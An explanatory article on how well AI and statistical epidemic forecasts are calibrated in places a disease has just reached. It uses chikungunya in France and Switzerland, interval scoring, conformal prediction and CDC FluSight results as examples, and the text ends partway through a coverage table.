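# How well calibrated are AI epidemic forecasts when a disease reaches a place with little or no local data?

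## What an epidemic forecast claims and how the claim is checked

An epidemic forecast is an estimate of how many people a disease will infect, hospitalize or kill in a given place over a given period. Health agencies use forecasts to plan hospital beds, staffing and mosquito spraying. The methods run from one-line statistical rules to large neural networks. Forecasters can't predict exact counts, so they usually give a range with a probability attached, such as a 95% chance of between 50 and 200 cases. They learned to set these ranges mostly in places with years of records, and it is harder to know how reliable the ranges are where a disease has only just arrived.

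One example is chikungunya in France. Mosquitoes carry the virus from person to person, and it causes fever and joint pain that can last for months. *Surveillance and control efficacy of the Bergerac, France, 2025 chikungunya outbreak* reports four outbreaks and 32 locally acquired cases in mainland France from 2010 to 2024. In 2025 travellers brought the virus in from a large epidemic on the island of Réunion. The tiger mosquito, which can transmit it, was already established in France, and by November 809 people had caught the virus in 79 places.

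*A real-time mechanistic framework for early inference of chikungunya transmission* (Tegar, Brass and colleagues, 2026) models outbreaks in the 12 French municipalities that reported the earliest cases in 2025. A first version, *Modelling and forecasting a potential chikungunya outbreak in France, 2025*, appeared while the outbreak was still under way. The 2026 paper compares a "95%" range for each outbreak's final size with the number of cases reported. Only 2 of the 12 ranges contain the reported number, including the one for Fréjus, which was 33.3 to 213.2 cases against 84 reported. Nine ranges were too high, including the one for Salon-de-Provence, which was 1,009.5 to 3,196 cases against 12 reported. The range for Claix was too low, at 0.2 to 0.8 cases against five reported.

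The low case counts don't clearly show that the forecasts were bad. The projections assumed no response to the outbreaks, but French health workers sprayed at night, cleared breeding sites and searched door to door for cases. Tegar and colleagues credit this work for the low counts in Salon-de-Provence and several other towns. They may well be right, but then no low count could have contradicted the high ranges, because nobody observed the summer without these measures.

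The ranges also cover less uncertainty than "95%" suggests. The team had real weather only up to 13 June, so it filled in the rest of 2025 with the weather of each of the ten previous years. The ranges reflect only the differences among those ten scenarios. They leave out uncertainty about when the virus arrived, although in Claix a start date about a week later raised the projection from under one case to between three and five. They also leave out chance, which matters a great deal when an outbreak consists of one infected person and a few mosquitoes. The range for Claix was 0.2 to 0.8 cases, which contains no whole number, so the actual number of cases could not have fallen inside it.

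### What a stated range means

Most readers would expect "95%" to describe a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with the stated probability. Forecasters build these intervals from quantiles. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. A 50% interval leaves a 25% probability on each side of it, and a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side.

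A confidence interval around an estimate differs from a forecast's prediction interval, though both are often labelled "95%". The Chinese city of Foshan recorded four local chikungunya cases in 2019 and then 4,754 in 19 days of July 2025. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological characteristics and transmission dynamics of the early stage Chikungunya fever outbreak*, estimated a reproduction number of 16.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.0 to 17.5. The reproduction number is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the transmissibility of the 2025 chikungunya fever outbreak in Foshan, China*, reported a median of 7.2807 and quartiles of 7.2809 and 7.2811. A median can't lie outside its quartiles, so this is presumably a slip. Their number covers a single step, from person to mosquito or from mosquito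 to person, so it has to be squared for comparison with the first estimate, which gives about 53 people per case.

Two teams studied the same outbreak and reported narrow ranges, but their estimates differed by a factor of three. Each range shows the uncertainty in one quantity estimated by one model with most of its assumptions fixed, and neither is a prediction interval for cases. Zhao and colleagues, for example, set the infectious period at 8 days in their main calculation, though values in the literature range from 2 to 14 days.

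Checking a prediction interval takes many forecasts, since even a perfect 95% interval misses the observed value one time in 20. Coverage is the share of observed values that fall inside the stated interval. Calibration is broader. It is how closely forecasters' stated probabilities match how often the events happen, at 50% as well as at 95%. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, and narrower intervals are better only if the forecasts are well calibrated.

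Statisticians often check calibration with a histogram of where each outcome fell in its forecast's distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the bars are level. Taller bars at both ends mean the forecast ranges were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide.

### Scoring width and misses together

A forecaster can easily get the right coverage with useless forecasts. For example, a forecaster could give 19 out of 20 towns a range from zero to the whole population, and give the last town a range that can't be right. Coverage would be exactly 95%, but nobody would learn anything about the epidemic from these ranges.

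The usual remedy is a score that charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval running from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$, and an observed value $y$, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a 95% interval $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each case by which the outcome overshoots the range costs 40 points.

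The factor $2/\alpha$ ensures that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. For example, moving the upper end of a 95% interval up by one case always adds 1 to the width, and it cuts the penalty by 40 if the outcome lies above that end. The move therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the probability that a 95% interval should leave above its upper end.

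The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median $m$. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for $K$ intervals as

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The weighted interval score (WIS) has the same units as the data, so for a forecast of cases, a WIS of 8 means roughly that the forecast was off by 8 cases, allowing for its stated uncertainty. US forecasters in the COVID-19 pandemic submitted the median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater, calls WIS the field's de facto standard.

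An example with two intervals shows how the score works. Forecast A has a median of 100 cases, a 50% interval of 80 to 125 and a 95% interval of 50 to 200. Forecast B has the same median but wider intervals, 60 to 170 (50%) and 20 to 500 (95%). The table shows the parts of each score after division by 2.5.

| | A, 110 cases occur | B, 110 cases occur | A, 300 cases occur | B, 300 cases occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
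| Distance from median | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 50% interval | 4.5 | 11.0 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 | 4.8 | 41.5 | 4.8 |
| WIS | 8.0 | 17.8 | 156.0 | 107.8 |

If 110 cases occur, both forecasts are right, but B scores 9.8 points worse because it is wider. If 300 occur, B scores 48.2 points better. Of those points, 36.7 come from its 95% interval, which still contains the outcome, and 11.5 come from its 50% interval, which misses by less than A's. If these were the only two possible outcomes, B would score better on average once the chance of 300 cases passed about 17%. A forecaster who thinks a new virus has a one-in-four chance of taking off should therefore submit B, even though it will score worse than A in most seasons.

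The score penalizes unnecessarily wide intervals. A 95% interval of 0 to 10,000 would cover practically any outcome, but it would add a 100-point penalty to every forecast.

A model whose ranges are too wide can still get a better weighted interval score (WIS) than a better-calibrated one. Bracher and colleagues rescored two models from the 2016–17 US influenza season. One model's 80% intervals had covered 88% of outcomes, and the other's had covered all of them. The model with 100% coverage had the better WIS because the two sets of intervals were about equally wide and the other model was also penalized for outcomes outside its intervals.

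WIS has a weakness that matters for new diseases. Its penalties grow only in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome, so it penalises a forecast fairly lightly for putting almost no probability on what happened. The older logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to the value that occurred, and it becomes infinitely bad if that probability was zero. In the 2016–17 data, two models with sensible centres but far too little probability in their tails did well on WIS and very badly on the logarithmic score. Bracher and colleagues prefer WIS for hard-to-predict epidemics, but they grant that the logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single misguided forecast could have severe consequences. A virus entering a new region looks like such a case.

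### Who makes the forecasts, and what a hub does

Statistical models extrapolate from past counts. The simplest one predicts that the last observed value will continue, with a range around it, and forecasters use it as the baseline that more complex models should beat.

Mechanistic models start from how infection spreads. The classic one divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

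$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\frac{\beta S I}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{\beta S I}{N}-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $\gamma$ the rate of recovery, and the outbreak grows while $\beta S/N$ exceeds $\gamma$. Related models add more groups, and the model of Zhao and colleagues has five groups of people and three of mosquitoes. A model like this can run for a town with no case history. The French one needed only the weather, the population density and an arrival date, but everything else in it had to come from other places or from the laboratory.

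Machine-learning models fit patterns in data with few assumptions about transmission. Common kinds are random forests, which average many decision trees; LSTMs, neural networks that retain information from earlier in a time series; and graph neural networks, which link neighbouring regions. Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* that much of this work produces a single number with no range. Researchers often add a range afterwards using conformal prediction, which sets the width from the model's past errors.

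Pretrained time-series models, the newest type, are large networks trained on huge collections of series from many fields. Applying one to a disease it was never trained or tuned on is called zero-shot forecasting. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one.

These families overlap. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) concerns hybrids, neural networks whose training includes the transmission equations. For its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sorted models partly by keywords in their descriptions. The word "Bayesian" was enough to put a model in the AI group, and a model could belong to several groups.

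FluSight, CDC's influenza programme, is a forecast hub, a shared system to which many teams submit forecasts in one format for the organisers to combine and score. In the 2023–24 season, 28 teams submitted forecasts from 36 models. Each week they forecast flu hospital admissions for the current week and up to three weeks ahead in every US state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. CDC produced a baseline and an ensemble, which was the median of the eligible forecasts. Because all teams forecast the same numbers before anyone knows them, their forecasts can be compared fairly and without hindsight.

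Hubs usually report relative WIS, which is a model's score divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. Large absolute errors dominate an average of raw scores. If the French ranges are treated as prediction intervals, the miss in Salon-de-Provence has an interval score of about 42,000 and the miss in Claix has one of about 169, so Claix, the one town where the model gave too low a figure, barely affects their average. Bracher and colleagues defend the raw scale on the ground that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. For the 2023–24 season, CDC scored logarithms of the counts instead, to keep large states from dominating. The logarithmic scale is more informative about places with few cases.

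### What an average can hide

Average coverage can also hide poor calibration in particular places. Suppose 50 places each receive a weekly forecast with a 95% interval for 20 weeks, and 950 of the 1,000 intervals contain the outcome. Overall coverage is exactly 95%. But if all 50 misses are in the same three places, coverage is 17% there and 100% everywhere else, where the intervals are too wide.

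In real data, average coverage can hide bad weeks. Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that the ensemble's 95% intervals one week ahead covered 85.79% of outcomes across the 2022–23 season, but only 29% in the worst week, in November 2022. *EpiFlow* defines coverage for each date as the share of locations whose interval contained the outcome, which makes bad weeks visible. To find a location with poor coverage, an evaluator has to follow that location over time, but a town with its first case has no history to follow.

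Small counts also distort coverage, because cases come in whole numbers. If nine weeks out of ten have no cases, any interval that includes zero will cover at least 90% of weeks, even if it is a correctly calculated 50% interval. Pooling many places with few cases will therefore make coverage look excellent, regardless of how well the model forecasts the weeks that do have cases.

### Few counts, no counts and unfamiliar behaviour

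"Little or no local data" runs together situations that put a forecaster in quite different positions.

Some places have the disease but few recorded cases. Guainía, in Colombia, has 835 weeks of dengue data, and the weekly count never goes above 22. Foshan had four chikungunya cases before 2025. A forecaster can fit a model to such a record and check the model's ranges, but the check is slow, and the weeks that matter most are the rarest in the data.

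Some places have no local counts because nobody has ever caught the disease there. The French region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine had no recorded local chikungunya before 2025. *Lessons from an investigation of an autochthonous chikungunya outbreak in Bergerac* reports that by 27 October 2025 the region had 17 outbreaks and 154 cases, 100 of them in the small town of Bergerac. On 4 November 2026 the Swiss canton of Ticino confirmed that four people had been infected on the Magadino plain, which La Télé's *Chikungunya : premiers cas de transmission locale en Suisse* (2026) reported as the first local transmission in Switzerland. Corriere del Ticino's *Quattro casi autoctoni di febbre Chikungunya in Ticino* (2026) noted that the cases were not unexpected, since the tiger mosquito had already settled in the canton, but that is not a calibrated probability. Because Ticino had no past forecast errors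 to measure, the width of any forecast range for it had to be based on something other than local errors.

Even in a place with plenty of data, a forecaster's ranges can fail after a respectable record of coverage if the disease behaves in an unfamiliar way. The United States has tracked influenza for decades, but after almost no flu in 2020–21, the 2022–23 season started early, rose steeply through October and November, and peaked at 26,600 weekly hospital admissions in early December. The week of 29% coverage fell in the middle of that climb. The hospital counts were also a fairly new series, which probably made forecasting harder.

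## Why stated ranges fail where there are no local data

A forecast range that is wide enough in one place will usually be too narrow in a new one, even if the model is good. This is a problem for places with no forecast errors of their own, such as Ticino, where the natural choice is to borrow a width that has worked elsewhere. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much too narrow the borrowed range will be.

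### Places differ from one another

Suppose a model forecasts weekly dengue cases in many districts. Case counts tend to vary by multiples, so this invented example uses their natural logarithms. On that scale, the counts in each district are normally distributed around the district's usual level, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The usual levels are also normally distributed around the model's central estimate, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

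In a district with a long record, the forecaster knows the usual level, so the only uncertainty to include is the standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 1.57 on the log scale, or a factor of $e^{1.57}\approx 4.8$. If the central estimate is 50 cases, the interval runs from about 10 to 240.

In a new district, the forecaster doesn't know the usual level either. Variances add, so the standard deviation becomes

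$$\sqrt{0.8^2+1.2^2}\approx 1.44$$

and the interval has to reach $1.96\times 1.44\approx 2.83$ each way, a factor of about 17. Around the same central estimate of 50, it runs from about 3 to 845 cases.

If the forecaster uses the narrower interval in the new district, its ends lie only $1.57/1.44\approx 1.09$ standard deviations from the centre. A normal variable falls that close to its mean about 72% of the time, so more than one outcome in four falls outside the stated 95% interval.

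The 72% is an average over many new districts. The narrow interval covers 95% of weeks in a district whose usual level matches the model's estimate, but 15% in a district whose usual level is two standard deviations higher, about 11 times the estimate.

All of this optimistically assumes that the model's central estimate is right on average across new districts. If the estimate is too low by a factor of three, coverage drops to about 60% for the narrow interval and about 88% for the wide one. This could happen if people in the known districts have some immunity from earlier epidemics and people in the new ones have none.

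The forecaster also has to estimate the 1.2 from the known districts. With only five of them, an estimate of 1.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.4, even if the forecaster knows each district's usual level exactly. Thousands of weekly counts from those districts wouldn't narrow this range much, because there would still be only five districts.

Outbreak risk can differ greatly between nearby places. *Potential Risk of Dengue and Chikungunya Outbreaks in Northern Italy* uses a model of tiger mosquito populations to estimate how many people one chikungunya case would infect at ten sites. The seasonal peak ranges from 0.25 people in Strigno to 2.9 in Feltre. An outbreak can grow only if each case infects more than one person on average, so by these estimates chikungunya could spread in Feltre but would die out in Strigno. These are modelled values, not observed outbreaks.

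### Chance in the first chains of infection

Even a forecaster who knew a town's reproduction number exactly would be unsure what will happen there. The first patient may stay indoors, or the mosquito that bites them may die before it can pass on the virus.

Epidemiologists describe this with a branching process, in which each infected person infects a random number of others, with an average of $R$. Let $p_j$ be the probability of infecting exactly $j$ people, and let $q$ be the probability that a chain started by one person eventually dies out. The chain dies out only if every chain started by the people they infect also dies out, so

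$$q=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}p_j\,q^{j}$$

and $q$ is the smallest solution of this equation between 0 and 1.

If everybody is equally infectious, the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, and the equation becomes $q=e^{-R(1-q)}$. Usually some people infect many others and most infect nobody. The standard choice is then the negative binomial distribution, which has a dispersion parameter $k$ that gets smaller as infection becomes more uneven:

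$$q=\left(1+\frac{R(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

*Quantifying the future risk of dengue under climate change in Japan* applies this equation to a single imported dengue case, with $k=1$ in the main analysis and $k=10$ and $k=0.1$ as checks. The paper describes $q$ as the chance that an infected person infects nobody, but the equation gives the chance that the whole chain of transmission eventually stops, which is larger. The table gives both probabilities for $R=1.5$, along with the chance that ten separate introductions all die out.

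| How evenly people infect others | First case infects nobody | One introduction dies out | Ten introductions all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly (Poisson) | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| Unevenly ($k=1$) | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Very unevenly ($k=0.1$) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Each case infects the same number of people on average in all three rows, so a model that tracks only averages would produce the same forecast for each. But the chance that a single introduction grows into a large outbreak is 58% in the top row and 7% in the bottom row.

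A $k$ of 0.1 is realistic for some diseases. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted a branching process to early COVID-19 outbreaks and estimated $k$ at about 0.1, which would mean that roughly 10% of infected people caused 80% of the spread. The value may differ for a mosquito-borne virus, and forecasters will rarely have a local estimate for a new place.

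In the bottom row, the average number of new cases in the fifth generation of infection is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. But there is a 92% chance that this generation has no cases, and in the other 8% of outcomes it has about 90 on average, so 7.6 is not a typical outcome. The French projection of 0.2 to 0.8 cases for Claix probably makes most sense as an average of this kind.

The forecast for such a town should be "probably nothing, possibly a large outbreak", which a central interval expresses poorly. With $k=0.1$, the 50% interval for further cases is 0 to 0, because 76% of first cases infect nobody. The 95% interval runs from zero to the size of an outbreak that takes off, which could be thousands of cases, and readers couldn't tell from it that 40 cases is much less likely than none. If $R$ were below about 1.15, the chance of a takeoff would be under 2.5%, and a correctly calculated 95%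 interval would leave out the large outbreak.

Forecasts are clearer when they give the probability of local spread separately. In *Nowcasting the Spread of Chikungunya Virus in the Americas* (2014), Johansson, Powers and colleagues did this as chikungunya moved through the Caribbean. They multiplied the probabilities that an infected traveller arrives, that the traveller infects at least one mosquito, and that at least one of those mosquitoes infects a person. For St. Vincent and the Grenadines, they estimated a 0.44 probability of local transmission over the first five months. The islands did report local cases, but checking whether 0.44 was a good estimate would take similar forecasts for many places.

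The reproduction number is uncertain in a new place. Johansson and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of plausible values for mosquito density, biting rate and the other parameters. At about 29°C, where transmission peaked, half of the resulting reproduction numbers lay between 1.7 and 6.5. With $k=1$ the extinction probability is $1/R$, so across that middle half the chance that a single introduction dies out ranges from 15% to 59%.

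The equation also holds $R$ constant, but $R$ falls when the mosquito season ends. *Quantifying infectious disease epidemic risks* points out that the risk of a substantial outbreak from an imported case changes through the year with weather and mosquito numbers, so a chain of infections that could grow in July may die out in October. In Feltre, even with a modelled peak of 2.9 infections per case, the chance that one imported case would start an outbreak never rose above 38.3%.

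The number of imported cases matters too. According to *The interplay of climate, intervention and imported cases*, Guangzhou, China, recorded four times as many imported dengue cases as usual in May and June 2014, the year of a very large outbreak there. In *Assessing the impact of intervention strategies on dengue dynamics in Shenzhen, China*, reported cases in Shenzhen had a correlation of 0.485 with an outbreak probability that takes imported infections into account, and 0.091 with the reproduction number alone. Even the higher correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation, so much of it was due to chance or factors the model left out.

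### What health workers count changes after the first case

Forecasters mostly predict reported cases, and the share of infections that get reported can change quickly where a disease has just arrived. Many Caribbean doctors had never seen chikungunya in 2014 and could easily have mistaken a rare case for dengue, which was common. Laboratories and health agencies were new to testing for it and reporting it. Johansson and colleagues assumed that 80% of infections were reported, give or take 10 points, and warned that the known extent of the outbreak would lag behind the true one.

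Doctors look harder for cases once they know about an outbreak. In Guangzhou, health workers probably found and reported more imported cases after August 2014, when the outbreak began to get serious attention, so the Guangzhou analysis compares import numbers only for January to August.

In case reports, a rise in detection looks the same as a rise in infection. Suppose 100 people catch a virus every week, and the share that doctors detect rises from 10% to 40% over four weeks. Weekly reports then rise from 10 to 40. If one generation of infection takes two weeks, a forecaster who treats the reports as infections will conclude that each case infects two people, when the true number is one. The change in detection adds 1.39 to the natural log of reported cases, which is more than the standard deviation between districts in the dengue example. If detection was steady in the places the forecaster's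 past errors come from, those errors include none caused by a change like this.

Weak detection also makes forecasts hard to evaluate. The Caribbean model gave high probabilities of local transmission to several places that had reported no cases by 16 May 2014. Johansson and colleagues offered three possible reasons: doctors had missed or not yet confirmed the cases, a likely event had by chance not happened, or the model was wrong. The lack of reported cases is consistent with all three, so it can't show which is correct.

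### Conformal prediction and what it assumes

Conformal prediction looks like a way around these difficulties, because it makes no assumption about how the disease spreads or whether the model is any good. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the simplest version:

1. Split the past records into two halves and fit a model to one of them.
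2. Use the model to predict the other half, and record the size of each error, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort these $m$ errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$, rounded up.
4. The range for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

For a 95% range, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the forecaster takes the 95th smallest of 99 errors, or the largest of 19. With 18 or fewer errors, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of errors, and only an infinitely wide range keeps the guarantee.

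If the new error arises in the same way as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. A bad model makes large errors and so gets wide ranges, but those ranges still have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

Data are "the same kind of thing" in the precise sense, called exchangeable, if they would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but weeks of an epidemic aren't, since a week during a steep climb differs from a week in the off-season. Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, note that in a time series only infinitely wide ranges can guarantee coverage at a given moment, and that long-run coverage is the most a forecaster can realistically get.

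A new place breaks the condition in another way. In the dengue example, all the weeks from one district share that district's usual level, so they resemble each other more than they resemble weeks from elsewhere. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) points out that, in general, an observation from a new group isn't exchangeable with those from any single known group, or with the pooled data if some groups contributed more than one observation. Pooling 200 weeks from each of five districts gives 1,000 errors but still only five districts, so the ranges based on them look better supported than they are.

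*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of the distances between the distributions behind the old data points and the distribution behind the new one. This limit is useful when the forecaster has reason to think the distances are small, as with last month's data from the same town, but nobody can measure them for a town with no recorded cases.

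One repair is to treat each place, rather than each observation, as the unit. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, describe a method that gives each of $K$ known groups (here, places) the same total weight, $1/(K+1)$, however many observations it has. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinite error, which stands in for the unseen group. A 95% range is finite only if the infinite error has at most 5% of the weight, so $K$ must be at least 19. With exactly 19 places, the width equals the largest error in any of them. The modeller needs these 19 places in addition to any used to fit the model.

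Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, refit the model once for each known place, leaving that place out, and measure the errors there. They take a high quantile of the errors in each place, then a high quantile of those numbers across places. The resulting ranges are guaranteed, with a stated probability, to cover at least a chosen share of the outcomes in a new place, such as 95%. Setting that probability at 90% requires at least nine known places. The ranges can be very wide, and Duchi and colleagues suggest shrinking them with a small amount of data from the new place. They also prove that no method of this kind can in general guarantee coverage in each particular place.

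Both methods assume that places are exchangeable, so that a new one is in effect a random draw from the same pool. But chikungunya tends to establish itself first where mosquitoes are plentiful, summers are long and infected travellers are common, so the places where it has not yet become established are systematically different. On the cooler edge of a mosquito's range, the borrowed intervals may well be too high and too wide. In a city with dense housing and no previous exposure, they could easily be too low and too narrow.

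### Reweighting needs places like the new one

A forecaster who knows how the new place differs can try to correct for it. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the mix of conditions changes, such as temperature or population density, while the relation between those conditions and the outcome stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each past error by how much more common its conditions are in the new setting than in the old one:

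$$w(x)=\frac{\text{density of conditions } x \text{ in the new setting}}{\text{density of conditions } x \text{ in the known data}}$$

The forecaster then picks the error from the weighted list. As before, an error of infinity gets some of the weight, here the new point's own share, $w(x)/(\sum_i w(X_i)+w(x))$.

The researchers tested this weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% conformal ranges covered 90.2% of outcomes when the test data resembled the old data. When the researchers deliberately changed the mix of conditions, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting brought it back to 90.8%. Estimated weights worked about as well. Estimating them requires data on conditions in the new setting but not on outcomes, which suits epidemics, since a town with no cases still has weather records and a census.

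The method becomes less reliable the more a new place differs from the places already studied. Suppose a forecaster has 100 past errors, 90 from warm weeks and 10 from cool ones.

If the new town has as many cool weeks as warm ones, each warm error gets a weight of about 0.56 and each cool one a weight of 5. By a common rule of thumb for unequal weights, the 100 errors then carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. For a forecast in a cool week, the infinite error gets 4.8% of the weight, so a 95% range is still finite, but it would be infinite if that share exceeded 5%.

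If the new town has only cool weeks, the warm errors get no weight. The infinite error gets 1/11 of the total weight, or 9%. Because this is more than the 5% that a 95% range can leave out, the range becomes infinite.

If the forecaster has no cool weeks on record, the formula divides by zero. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires overlap, meaning that any conditions possible in the new setting must also be possible in the known data.

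An infinite range at least shows that there are no comparable data, but software can hide it. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated some of their weights with random forests, which in about 2% of cases gave a probability of 1 that a point came from the new setting, implying an infinite weight. To avoid numerical problems, they capped the probability at 0.99. This was sensible in an experiment where they had created the overlap themselves. In a forecast for a region the disease has just reached, the same cap would produce an ordinary-looking interval even when there are no comparable data on record.

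Stated ranges can also fail when the recorded conditions overlap. Two towns with the same temperature and population density can differ in immunity, how people store water and how readily doctors order tests. The relation between conditions and cases then differs between the towns, and weights based on temperature and density can't correct for that. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) treats the new setting as an unknown mixture of known groups and trains a classifier to estimate the mixture. This helps when the new setting contains more of a group that was already hard to predict, but the mixture assumption fails for a town unlike any of the known groups.

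### Adjusting after each miss needs local outcomes

Another approach drops the assumptions about the data and learns from mistakes as they happen. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the stated level after each outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that adjusts the width directly. If $q_t$ is the half-width of the range at time $t$, then

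$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. For a 95% range, each miss adds $0.95\eta$ to the half-width and each success takes off $0.05\eta$, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

The long-run share of misses then approaches 5% whatever the data do, even if an adversary chooses them. But "long-run" can be very long. Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ outcomes the share of misses differs from the target by at most

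$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the starting miss rate and $\gamma$ the step size. With their step size of 0.005 and a 95% range, this is about 191 divided by $T$. For the first 200 outcomes the bound exceeds 95 percentage points, so it rules out nothing, not even a miss every time. With weekly data that is nearly four years. Getting the bound down to five points would take 3,820 weeks, or about 73 years.

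This bound is a worst case, and the method normally settles down much faster. A larger step also helps, since at 0.05 the bound reaches five points after 400 weeks, but it makes the ranges less stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, even on well-behaved data, a constant step makes the ranges keep swinging between covering nearly everything and covering almost nothing. Average coverage comes out right, but the range for any particular week may be useless. Li and Rodríguez add that most of these methods adjust each level separately, so a 50% interval can end up wider than the 95% one. This is a practical problem for hubs because CDC doesn't accept such forecasts.

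The problem is worse in a quiet place, because every week with no cases counts as a success for any range that includes zero, so the range keeps shrinking. After a year of such weeks, the half-width is $2.6\eta$ smaller, and it takes nearly three misses to restore it. The range is therefore narrowest when the virus arrives, although a health agency most needs it to be right in the early weeks of an outbreak.

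When a disease first reaches a new place, there are no local outcomes, so the forecaster has to base the width of the range on experience elsewhere. Mallick and colleagues developed a method for the following weeks, when a few local observations are available. It uses half of them to shift the prediction towards the local average and adds the errors on the other half to those from known places. Its coverage guarantee holds from the first local observation if the groups are exchangeable, the size of a group is unrelated to its behaviour, and the observations within a group are independent draws from one distribution. They tested the method on simulated data and on incomes from the American Community Survey, where these conditions are plausible. The last two are doubtful in an epidemic, because the places with the longest records are often those where the disease spreads best, and the first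 three weeks of an outbreak are a poor sample of the next ten.

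## How CDC's respiratory forecast hubs have performed

If past errors are a poor guide to unfamiliar conditions, forecast ranges should miss most often when an epidemic changes course. Most of the evidence for this comes from forecast hubs. CDC has run FluSight nearly every year since 2013, and in April 2020 it started a COVID-19 hub with a University of Massachusetts laboratory. By May 2022 the COVID-19 hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

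### How FluSight builds its ensemble

Until the pandemic, FluSight teams forecast the share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness. In 2021–22 CDC switched the target to weekly hospital admissions of patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. Hospitals did not have to report this number until 2 February 2022, so teams had very little history to fit their models to. Even for the 2024–25 season, Shemetov and Weber (2025) counted effectively only two usable seasons of hospital data in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, because the pandemic had made the first two too unusual to train on.

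CDC sets the range of its baseline from past week-to-week changes. It builds the ensemble by taking the median of the models' values at each quantile level, so the upper end of the ensemble's 95% interval is the median of the models' upper ends.

Taking the median protects the ensemble from one badly wrong model, but it can also discard a correct outlier. Suppose three models forecast next month's weekly admissions in a state, with 95% intervals of 100 to 200, 110 to 220 and 400 to 600. The ensemble takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, which gives an interval of 110 to 220. If hospitals then admit 500 people, the ensemble misses badly, though the third model's interval included that number. Pooling the three models' probabilities with equal weight would give an interval of roughly 110 to 570, if each forecast is bell-shaped. Models probably disagree in this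 way most often at a turning point, when some forecasts already reflect the change and others don't.

### Flu seasons from 2021 to 2026

In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis and colleagues found that five of 21 submitted models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 11 of 16 did in 2022–23. (The published counts, six of 23 and 12 of 18, include CDC's own baseline and ensemble.) The ensemble beat the baseline overall in both seasons, and in 2022–23 it matched or beat it in every jurisdiction.

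The ensemble's ranges were less impressive. The table shows what percentage of outcomes its 95% intervals contained.

| Season | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Worst week, 1 week ahead | Worst week, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89 | 86 | 85 | 83 | 75 | 62 |
| 2022–23 | 86 | 82 | 79 | 78 | 29 | 15 |

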